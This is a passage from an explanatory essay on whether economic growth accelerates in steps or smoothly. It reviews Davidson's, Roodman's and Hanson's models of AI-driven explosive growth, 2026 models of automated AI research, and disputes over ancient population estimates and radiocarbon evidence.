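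The hard-steps part of the argument is weak. Carter's formula gives the probability of an event, but Naudé applies it to the size of the economy. When he fits it to existing estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700, he gets a *k* of 0.6 instead of 6. He then constructs a new output series that assumes six steps, so the series can't be evidence for them. The value of *k* also depends on the starting date. If he counted from the appearance of modern humans 300,000 years ago instead of from the year 1, the same rise in output would give a *k* of about 220.

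The dates don't fit either, because English fertility did not peak until 1871, according to Galor and Weil, and the demographic transition is supposed to be one of the steps completed by 1700. Growth also accelerated greatly within the period that averaged 1.84%, with world output doubling much faster after 1950 than in the nineteenth century.

Even if Naudé's argument were right, it would not rule out another jump in growth. He accepts that artificial superintelligence could raise growth to 35% a year, and calculates that at that rate waste heat would boil the oceans within about 26 years.

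### Whether a steady century is long enough

The American record covers about 1.5% of the time since farming began. Coefficient Giving considers 120 years of steady growth too little evidence to rule out faster growth in the future. It adds that anyone who believes in past step changes has to explain why there will be no more.

Someone in 1600 could have made the same argument for stagnation, with a longer record to support it. English productivity was about where it had been more than three hundred years earlier, in the late thirteenth century, and real wages had been falling for 150 years. The printing press had been in use for a century and a half without making ordinary workers richer, much as computers later failed to lift American growth above 2%. Yet English productivity began to grow at about that time.

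The steady growth of the American economy over 150 years is only weak evidence against another speed-up. On the rough assumption that speed-ups come at random about once every 5,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 150 years is 97%. But the same assumption gives only a 2% chance of one in the next hundred years. The farmer's mistake is a reason not to rule out another speed-up, but it does not make one likely soon. Forecasting one soon would require a cause, or a reason to count in doublings of output instead of years, as Hanson does.

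Unlike the farmer, supporters of a single break can explain what changed and why it cannot change again. Production can escape its dependence on land only once, families that already have one or two children cannot cut births much further, and the share of people doing research cannot rise another 1,500-fold. This explanation is a much stronger argument than the steady 2% growth alone.

Even if correct, this view shows only that the old causes of acceleration are used up. Jones cites the steady record of American growth but thinks automation could speed growth up. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth settles at 2% because people have only two ways of producing things, one that needs land and one that doesn't. A third method that needed no human labour would remove labour as the next limit, and growth would no longer have to settle at the same rate.

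## The view that machines able to do human work would restart the acceleration

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argues that machines able to do everything people do could make growth speed up again by restoring the feedback between output, population and ideas that drove the earlier acceleration. That feedback broke down with the demographic transition, but factories can build more computers and robots regardless of how many children families choose to have.

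An input to production is accumulable if investing output can produce more of it. Capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) has always been accumulable. Technology is too, as long as richer societies do more research. Labour was accumulable only while the economy was Malthusian, and machines that replace workers would make it accumulable again.

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when birth rates in rich countries began to fall. Growth in those countries settled at a steady rate some twenty years later. For the world as a whole, both changes came only after the 1960s. These dates fit the argument only loosely. Children take decades to become workers or inventors, so falling birth rates should slow technological progress only after a long delay. Post-war recovery also helped to make the 1960s exceptional.

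### Reinvesting in every input

Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy uses arithmetic to show what happens when an economy can accumulate every input. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise each input to two units. Doubling the workers, factories and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology makes both copies twice as productive, so output doubles again, to four units.

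The second generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output is multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9 and reaches 36. In the third generation each input gains 36 units, and output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. The first generation multiplied output by 4, the second by 9 and the third by 49.

The acceleration comes from technology. If technology stayed at one unit, output would double every generation. The economist Robert Solow's growth model, which most textbooks teach, avoids an explosion by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

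In Roodman's example, a unit of output always buys a unit of technology. This leaves out an important difficulty, which is that technology may become harder to improve as it advances. Suppose instead that a unit of output buys only 1/*A*³ units of technology, where *A* is the current level of technology. According to Coefficient Giving, Roodman's model gives an exponent of 3 for twentieth-century American research data. The table compares the original example with two variations. In the last column, labour also stays at one unit, and labour, capital and human capital count equally in production.

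| Generation | Output if every input grows | Output if ideas also get harder to find | Output if ideas get harder to find and labour is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 36 | 15 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1,764 | 73 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.3 million | 488 | 33 |

When ideas get harder to find but labour still grows with output, growth slows a little in the second generation and then speeds up. In the fourth generation alone, output rises almost sevenfold. If ideas get harder to find and labour is fixed, the factor by which output grows falls each generation, from 3.2 to 2.1. This is roughly how Davidson explains the difference between the long acceleration and the twentieth century.

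### The condition for acceleration

The general condition is easiest to see by starting with fixed technology. Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A*·*K*^*m*·*L*^(1−*m*).

The power *m* is capital's share of output, which is about 0.4 today. Doubling the number of machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only 32%, because there are not enough people to run them all. Each further machine adds less than the last. Eventually all investment goes into replacing machines that wear out, and growth stops.

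If machines can do all the work, *m* rises to 1 and the formula becomes *Y* = *A·K*. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. If people invest a fraction *s* of output and a fraction *w* of the machines wears out each year,

growth rate = *s·A* − *w*.

For example, suppose people invest a quarter of output, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and machines produce output equal to their own value each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 1 − 0.10, or 15% a year, about five times today's rate, without any new inventions. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year; at 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months. To reach 30% with the same investment rate, machines would have to produce 1.6 times their own value each year.

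Growth with fixed technology is fast but does not accelerate. Acceleration requires research, which improves technology according to

growth rate of *A* = (research input)·*A*^(−*d*).

The parameter *d* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It equals 1 − *φ* in the formula that Kremer took from Jones. When *d* is 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard. If only people do research, the number of researchers must then grow by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year.

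Now suppose that capital also helps with research, and that its share there is *m* as well. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, some of which becomes new machines, which raise output further. Once this process has run its course, there are 1/(1 − *m*)% more machines, and they add *m*/(1 − *m*)% to the research input. Meanwhile, the next improvement has become *d*% harder. Growth accelerates if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty:

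*m*/(1 − *m*) > *d*.

This is a simplified form of a condition that Davidson derives from work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Davidson takes a *d* of about 3 from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of American research, and considers this cautious because other estimates are lower.

| Capital's share, *m* | Extra research from 1% better technology | Extra difficulty when *d* is 3 | Does growth accelerate? |
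|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (about today's value) | 0.67% | 3% | No |
| 0.75 | 3% | 3% | Exactly at the threshold |
| 0.9 (full automation, with land at 0.1) | 9% | 3% | Yes |

In the last row, *m* is below 1 even with full automation, because production still needs land and natural resources, whose supply is fixed. With land's share at a tenth, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would cancel the acceleration only if *d* were above 9, meaning that each doubling of technology made the next 1% improvement more than 512 times as hard.

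The result is more sensitive to land's share than to *d*. If land accounted for a quarter of both production and research, *m* could not exceed 0.75, and a *d* of 3 would be just enough to prevent acceleration. If land's share were one-third, Kremer's generous estimate for farming societies, full automation would increase research by only 2% while difficulty rose by 3%. Land matters much less in a modern economy, but an economy that ran on machines might need far more energy and materials.

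The effect also depends on which work the machines can do. If they replace people in research but not in production, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% and research by at most 1%. Growth then accelerates only if *d* is below 1, which the economy-wide estimate of 3 rules out. If they replace people only in production, growth can still accelerate, provided that land is not a constraint. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of models in which AI can do essentially all work. Automating production would raise growth dramatically in nearly all of them, while automating research alone might not.

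All these conditions assume that enough machines can replace any worker. If people still had to do a few essential tasks, those tasks could limit growth.

### How much harder ideas get

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because of enormous increases in labour and investment, as research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad uses these cases to argue against a sustained explosion in the intelligence of AI systems.

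The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes chips about three million times better. An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over that improvement implies a *d* of only about 0.2, so each doubling made further progress about 14% harder. If better chips let proportionally more AI researchers work on chips, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty. The estimate of *d* for the whole economy is much higher because decades of fast growth in research produced only modest gains in overall productivity. But Thorstad is right that a past trend does not show how long progress can last. In the article, he reports that many forecasters expect the doubling of chip capacity to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

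The long acceleration may instead have ended because *d* rose in the twentieth century, making new ideas harder to find, and falling birth rates may have had little to do with it. Jones's work on ten thousand years of history suggests a *d* of about 0.5, far below the 3 that Bloom and colleagues found in modern data.

Davidson concluded that this difference could not explain the change. In the models he examined, at either value of *d*, growth accelerates when labour is accumulable and settles at a constant rate when the population grows at its own pace. Falling birth rates are therefore the better explanation within these models, though the models themselves may be wrong. Roodman's estimate of the difficulty of research, based on data going back to 10,000 BC, fits this explanation badly. It is so low that growth should have continued to accelerate even without accumulable labour. Davidson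 suggests that one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research, may have made ideas look easier to find than they were.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson used a standard growth model to estimate the effect of machines replacing workers. This work is separate from his theory of growth modes, and its assumptions are deliberately cautious. Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year and population grows by 1.5%, whatever happens to output. He also assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year.

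At first, computers are too expensive to replace people and only help them work. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. The formula for steady growth is

(0.010 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year,

which doubles output every 16 years. Once computers are cheap enough to do people's jobs, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, and population growth no longer matters:

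(0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months. That is above Davidson's 30% threshold but about forty times slower than doubling every two weeks.

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant after computers replaced workers, the second formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, the same as before. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, it would give 25%. Automation has such a large effect in this model because it makes the price of labour, a quarter of the economy by weight, fall as fast as the price of computers.

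Hanson also considered jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers value being served by a person. If such jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. In another variation, technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Moving less than 4% of labour's weight to computers then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 4% removes steady growth, so that output accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive to small amounts of automation is a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson kept the fixed rates in his main model.

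### Models of automated AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so models published in 2026 are mostly about what happens when AI speeds up its own development. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the basic equation that many of them share. If more efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, useful research rises by a factor of 2^*ψ*, where *ψ* is at most 1 because some of the researchers will duplicate each other's work. But the next improvement is 2^*d* times as hard to find. Progress in software accelerates if *ψ* is greater than *d*, even if the number of chips stays the same.

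Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this idea to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so alone.

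The working paper, released in April by the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, a singularity, the point at which the formulas reach infinity, occurs within six years of fully automating software research if just 5% of the work in other sectors is also automated. This holds despite bottlenecks, as long as further tasks are automated quickly enough.

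Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is today. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. They estimate that AI could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point has been rising. They describe the calculation as rough, and the reports it relies on may not measure research productivity well.

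*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio, dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. When the ratio is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the last. If companies share their improvements, the ratio for the industry can be above 1 even when it is below 1 for every company. Rising difficulty can also end a period of acceleration.

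Ord argues that these models make infinite growth look easier than it is because they leave out the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce an improved successor, including any experiments and training. Suppose each system designs a successor twice as capable. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than a month, capability ends up doubling once a month, which is extremely fast but only exponential. If the improvement factor also rose with each generation, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date.

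Ord also describes growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to a power of *A*. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of *A*, it rises by the same amount each time *A* doubles, and *A* outgrows any exponential curve. In models that allow only powers of *A*, acceleration always leads to a singularity.

Many models of AI research treat more efficient software as if it were a larger workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure in the field. The paper distinguishes efficiency, or how much research a computer can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, from capability, or the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Ord points out that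 modelling efficiency alone describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. The real effect could be larger than such a model predicts if AI research improves capability, or smaller if the tasks AI cannot do slow the rest.

### From better software to more output

Faster progress in AI does not necessarily speed up growth in world output. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. World output rose by only about a quarter over the same period.

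They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at tasks that improve AI, such as making training code more efficient, without becoming much better at running a hospital or a building site. The research loop requires only the narrow skills, so it could accelerate while most of the economy changed little. In the growth model, this is close to automating research without automating production.

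A faster software loop could still lead to faster economic growth if it produced AI able to do most other work. Davidson thought explosive growth would require much faster automation of a very wide range of tasks, including making goods, doing research and putting new technologies into use. He expected a "virtual worker", an AI able to do anything a highly skilled person could do remotely, to lead soon to good enough robots. In the growth models, output growth could take decades to reach 30% after full automation, because people would first have to build enough machines to add substantially to the human workforce. Davidson thought the delay would be years rather than decades.

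Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could, on its own, sustain accelerating AI progress after AI research is automated. The estimates are about 50% for the software loop, about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for the loop in which AI helps produce more chips. The two chip loops need laboratories and factories, so each cycle probably takes longer. These estimates are for AI progress, and world output could grow much more slowly.

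### An argument that does not need the historical curve

Only one of the two arguments for explosive growth depends on ancient data. According to this argument, growth accelerated in the past because labour could be accumulated, so it should accelerate again if machines make that possible again. If better estimates showed that growth did not speed up between 5000 BC and 1500, this argument would lose much of its support.

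The second part starts from models that economists built to fit a century of steady growth in rich countries. These models predict much faster growth when machines can replace workers. The calculation that gave 15% a year with fixed technology uses no historical data. Hanson's 45% likewise depends on assumptions about the modern economy, such as labour's weight in production and the fall in computer prices.

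Forecasts based on the historical curve are much more fragile, because two reasonable ways of extending the same record give dates half a century apart. Roodman's model has a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%. Davidson's alternative starts from the growth rate of recent decades and gives more weight to recent data. It assumes that future changes in the growth rate will resemble past ones, which averaged an increase of about 40% each time output doubled. Its median date is 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens.

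Hanson cited a forecast from his early work on growth modes to show that 45% growth was not absurd. Its median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed, and world growth is still about 3%. This is evidence against the extrapolation, but not against the model of machine intelligence, which only describes what would happen once machines were cheap enough to do nearly all human work.

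The economic argument is also an extrapolation, because its models are being used to describe an economy in which machines can replace all workers, and nobody has observed one. Critics add that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. China, one of the fastest-growing large economies, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, even though it could copy technology from elsewhere. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% a year was unprecedented around 1400, and so was 3% around 1900. His reply relies on the historical estimates, but only on the broad fact that growth has risen, not on a particular curve.

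Other possible obstacles include regulation and the time it takes to run physical experiments and for people to adopt new technology. Davidson argues that countries would have strong incentives to remove such obstacles and that a single country could be enough to start explosive growth. His argument is plausible for regulation but less so for experiments, which take time in every country.

### Davidson's forecast

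In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. For this estimate, he counted growth as explosive if income per person rose by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. Ten years at that rate would multiply average income almost fourteenfold.

He gave a 45% chance that a virtual worker would exist by 2080, early enough to affect growth before 2100. If it did, he gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 25% chance that an unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.80 and 0.75 gives 27%, and he added a small allowance for explosive growth from other causes.

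| Growth in income per person before 2100 | Davidson's 2021 probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but not explosive | about 8% |
| Close to recent rates (1.5% to 5%) | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. He thought slower growth was the most likely outcome, because he expected research to slow along with population growth if AI did not replace researchers. He wrote that on another day his estimate for explosive growth might have been anywhere from 15% to 60%, and the report's main conclusion was only that the chance was above 10%.

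Coefficient Giving now warns readers that some of the report may be out of date. Forethought's later percentages concern a different question, so they do not update the forecast. The 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080 predates the coding agents that now help build new AI systems, and it looks low today. Raising it to 90%, with everything else unchanged, would increase the chance of explosive growth to about 54%. The rest of the calculation depends on how an economy would respond to such machines, and Davidson had done very little research on the bottlenecks to which he assigned 25%.

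## Whether ancient population estimates can tell steps from a smooth curve

In both the step view and the smooth view, growth sped up greatly after about 1500, but the two differ on the thousands of years before that. If farming was a single growth mode, world output should have grown at roughly the same rate from the time farming spread until industry began. If growth depends on how many people there are to have ideas, it should have sped up over that period as the population rose. Early output figures are mostly population figures multiplied by a near-constant income per person, so the dispute is about whether population growth sped up, and the estimates may be too rough to settle it.

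### World population in AD 1

Historical estimates of the world's population in AD 1 range from 170 million to 400 million, according to a comparison published by the U.S. Census Bureau. Even the populations of the great empires are uncertain. According to World Population History's *Major Civilizations*, an imperial census counted about 60 million people in China, but historians' estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 45 million to twice that.

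If the population estimate for AD 1 is too low, the calculated growth rate will be too low before AD 1 and too high afterwards, and the reverse if the estimate is too high. Every row of the table starts from McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC. The Census Bureau's comparison also includes the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben.

| Source of the later figures | AD 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
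|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.042% | 0.039% |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 500 | 0.043% | 0.034% |
| Highest for AD 1, lowest for 1500 | 400 | 425 | 0.046% | 0.004% |

Growth speeds up by about 60% after AD 1 in the first row, hardly changes in the second, and slows down in the other two. The smooth view requires growth to speed up roughly as it does in the first row. With McEvedy and Jones's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500, growth sped up only if the population in AD 1 was below about 230 million. Their own estimate of 170 million is the lowest in the comparison, and the series that Kremer and Roodman used have almost the same figure.

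An error in the AD 1 population estimate affects the later growth rate more than the earlier one because the later rate covers a shorter period. Doubling the estimate raises yearly growth over the previous 10,000 years by only 0.007 percentage points, but lowers it over the next 1,500 years by 0.046 points, which is most of the growth rate originally estimated for that period.

The evidence for a step also depends on the population estimate for 5000 BC, close to the date when farming takes over in Hanson's fit. The Census Bureau's range for that year is 5 to 20 million. If the population was 5 million, the growth rate rose about sixteenfold, from 0.0045% a year over the previous five thousand years to 0.071% over the next five thousand. If it was 20 million, the rate rose only from 0.032% to 0.043%.

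### How McEvedy and Jones chose their figures

The economist Guinnane (2021) examined McEvedy and Jones's methods in a paper criticising economists' use of their figures. He concludes that for most countries their figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. They admitted that they had almost no data on Germany until the late Middle Ages, but gave it a population anyway. In their figures, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and 35% of all countries grow by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

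McEvedy and Jones preferred a low world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted the exponentially rising curve that, they wrote, everyone agreed on. A higher total would have left little or no growth in the first millennium. Anyone who uses their figures to infer the curve's shape is therefore partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones believed about it. Their method would also smooth out real surges and collapses.

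Other datasets are a weaker check than they seem. Maddison changed only 23% of McEvedy and Jones's country figures for the year 1000, and HYDE, a widely used environmental history database, also draws on their figures. McEvedy and Jones themselves took earlier estimates into account, so some of the agreement between their world totals and other people's does not come from independent evidence.

Ashraf and Galor used McEvedy and Jones's population estimates to test the Malthusian claim that better technology raised population. Guinnane also argues that the estimates are a poor test of this, because McEvedy and Jones often guessed a population from the kind of economy they thought a place had. For three-quarters of the countries in the Americas in their study, Ashraf and Galor calculated the population by dividing up a regional total, assuming equal density throughout the region.

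### Garfinkel's regression

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

Garfinkel still wanted to know what the old estimates would imply if they were right. He fitted them to the equation

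growth rate of *P* = *a*·*P*^*b*,

where *P* is population. If *b* is 0, growth is exponential. If *b* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, as Kremer and von Foerster found for the full record. Using only data from 10,000 BC to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that *b* lies roughly between −0.2 and 0.5.

World population rose about 150-fold over the period, so the growth rate would have risen twelvefold if *b* were 0.5, the top of the range, and fallen by almost two-thirds if *b* were −0.2, the bottom. The estimate rules out strict proportionality, which would mean a 150-fold rise in the growth rate, but not plain exponential growth or a substantial acceleration.

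The result also depends on how the periods are weighted. This regression gives a single century the same influence as five thousand years. When Garfinkel weighted periods by their length, *b* was clearly above zero for most of the end dates he tried. But that result came almost entirely from one period, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when the population supposedly grew by only a quarter. The estimated growth rate for that period could be seven times too low if the true population in 5000 BC was 20 million. When the period was left out, *b* was not clearly above zero until the end date reached roughly the Industrial Revolution.

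Adding modern data makes *b* larger but doesn't show whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps. Garfinkel points out that if the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would give a *b* well above zero, even though growth had sped up only once. Kremer's value of about 1 for the whole record is therefore compatible with a single jump in the growth rate.

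### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's review. He thought a regression on many short, noisy periods was a bad way to look for acceleration, and that comparing two long periods would be better. If the world grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, then at the same pace it would have grown 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, in the ten thousand years before AD 1. With 170 million people in AD 1, that would mean only 13,000 in 10,000 BC. Nobody thinks the population was that small, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

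The argument is sound, but it needs the right figures. By McEvedy and Jones's estimates, population grew only 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. The table repeats the calculation for different start and end dates.

| Figures used | Growth after AD 1 | Same pace over the previous 10,000 years | Estimated growth from 4 million in 10,000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's example, to 1700 | 5-fold | 13,000-fold | 43-fold |
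| McEvedy and Jones, to 1700 | 3.6-fold | 1,800-fold | 43-fold |
| McEvedy and Jones, to 1500 | 2.5-fold | 450-fold | 43-fold |
| United Nations, to 1750 | 2.6-fold | 250-fold | 75-fold |
| United Nations, to 1500 | 1.7-fold | 30-fold | 75-fold |

In the United Nations figures, whether growth slowed or sped up after AD 1 depends on the end date. Growth from AD 1 to 1500 was slower than growth before AD 1, but growth from AD 1 to 1750, the next date in the series, was faster. Christiano accepted that a wrong figure for AD 1 could undo his argument. He thought it quite plausible that the figure was wrong by a factor of two or more, and that an error that large would "totally kill any inference about growth rates".

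But he did not think this helped the step view. Setting aside the ancient figures still leaves a general rise over very long periods and a clear acceleration since 1500, where the data are better. He considered a smooth curve the simpler explanation of both. A model with three exponentials has more parameters and still fits the centuries since 1500 badly. He thought people take it seriously mainly because they already think of history as a series of revolutions.

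Garfinkel replied that historians have reasons for thinking so. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, most people farmed, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, because something would have to change them all together. Garfinkel thought they did change within a few centuries, whether or not anyone could explain why.

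They also disagreed about the centuries just before industrialisation, which are important to the smooth view. Europe's population grew by roughly 50% between 1500 and 1700. Garfinkel did not consider this unprecedented, because McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, and China did not industrialise afterwards. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also let farmers use land that was poor for wheat or rice. China's population surged again after 1700, but by one set of estimates income per person there fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Population can evidently grow fast for a century or two without much new technology other than new crops.

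Garfinkel ended up considering noisy hyperbolic growth and a one-off transition about equally plausible. He thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was that growth in each era followed no simple curve but stayed below some rough maximum.

### Any exponent above zero

Roodman joined the same discussion, mostly sided with Christiano, and objected that Garfinkel had focused mostly on whether the exponent was 1, when the important question was whether it was above 0. With any positive exponent, but not with an exponent of 0, growth accelerates and the formula eventually reaches infinity. The size of the exponent only affects how soon this happens. For an economy that starts out growing by 0.5% a year, it takes 200 years if the exponent is 1, 400 if it is 0.5 and 2,000 if it is 0.1.

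Rejecting an exponent of 1 therefore does little to show whether growth was accelerating. Roodman's estimate of about 0.55 is close to the top of Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700, and plain exponential growth is well inside it.

Roodman also thought that Garfinkel had criticized Kremer's regressions unfairly. Any curve fits if we call the gaps between it and the data "errors", so the useful test is whether the errors look random. If growth had jumped once, a smooth curve through the data should be too high for several periods in a row and then too low for several more. Kremer checked for patterns like this, and Garfinkel's example of a single jump in 1700 does not address them.

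### Roodman's test of the smooth model

Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy describes how he looked for the same kind of pattern in his own model. He fitted the model to data up to one date, simulated many possible paths to the next date, and checked where actual output fell among them. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations.

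Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier surge. All four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the results for the fourteen dates Roodman tested should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and a high result at one date should not make a high result at the next more likely. The chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile somewhere among the fourteen dates would then be only about 1%.

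Roodman, who built the most careful version of the smooth model, concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. In his reply to Garfinkel, he went further and conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic, and that he put significant weight on all the episodes being over.

But the test counts against his particular model more than against smooth acceleration in general. In his model, luck in each period is independent of luck in the period before. Christiano pointed out that a slow doubling is more likely to be followed by another slow one, and a model that allowed for this would produce runs of high or low results more often. It would also be harder to tell apart from a model with steps, whatever the data, because a smooth curve with a century of good luck looks much like a step.

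The low results since 1990 don't favour Hanson's version of the step view either, because his preferred model also predicted much faster growth. Roodman also objected that a sum of exponentials, read literally, means that industry was already growing 12,000 or even two million years ago and took that long to become large enough to notice. He knew of no simple theory in which the state of the economy determines when the next step comes.

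### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can also estimate population growth without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other material that laboratories can date. If a region has twice as many dated remains from one century as from another, it probably had more people then, after allowing for older remains being more likely to have decayed.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015), Zahid, Robinson and Kelly applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. The number of foragers there grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. European populations that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same long-run rate, as did populations in Australia and in North America as a whole.

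If this is right, it counts against the step view. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 130 times as fast as the hunting societies in Hanson's fit, and about half as fast as its farming societies. Taking up farming would then have less than doubled the growth rate, rather than multiplying it by 246 as in the fit.

A large speed-up could still have happened earlier. Zahid and colleagues note that growth of 0.04% a year, projected backwards from a billion people in 1800, leaves only a handful of people 50,000 years ago. There were more people than that, so long-run growth must have been slower earlier, or large declines must have interrupted it. The speed-up may have come with the warmer and steadier climate at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues think that climate or human biology set the long-run rate, because populations with such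 different ways of living grew equally fast. If a single change in climate caused the speed-up, it would be a poor guide to what a new technology might do.

The result is also hard to reconcile with a smooth curve. At 0.04% a year, population rises about 55-fold in ten thousand years. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen ninefold over that time, but the radiocarbon dates suggest it was steady. The dates also conflict with the population figures behind Garfinkel's weighted regression. If population grew steadily at 0.04% a year to reach 170 million in AD 1, it was about 23 million in 5000 BC, which is above even the Census Bureau's upper estimate.

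In Wyoming and Colorado, the long-run average growth rate was steady, but over periods of a few centuries population rose or fell at more than ten times that rate. Garfinkel looked at graphs from studies of several regions and saw large, sudden spurts, which the researchers often attributed to intensive farming. In many regions, the population then levelled off or declined. Roodman liked this part of Garfinkel's review best, because it suggested that farming brought distinct accelerations in different places. But we would also expect this pattern if farming raised the number of people a region could support without permanently raising their growth rate.

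There are reasons to be careful with the method. Correcting for decay lowers the growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado from 0.053% to 0.041%. Some apparent spikes come from the curve that laboratories use to convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar years. Christiano doubted that the dates could track population growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made, as they did when they took up farming. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the dates were useless for deciding between the two views. Zahid and colleagues compared their result with world population estimates from HYDE, which gave 0.043%, but this check is weaker than it looks because HYDE draws on McEvedy and Jones.

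Genetic and skeletal evidence has not settled whether farming sped up population growth. According to Zahid and colleagues, genetic studies of the question contradict one another, and some recent ones find that the main expansions began before farming. Skeletons in cemeteries suggest that women had about two more children each as people took up farming, but they do not show how much deaths increased. Under Zahid and colleagues' assumptions, women needed 4.11 births each to sustain growth of 0.04% a year. Two more births with no change in death rates would have meant growth of about 1.5% a year, doubling the population in less than fifty years. Growth that fast did not last, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

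### What the dispute changes about the future

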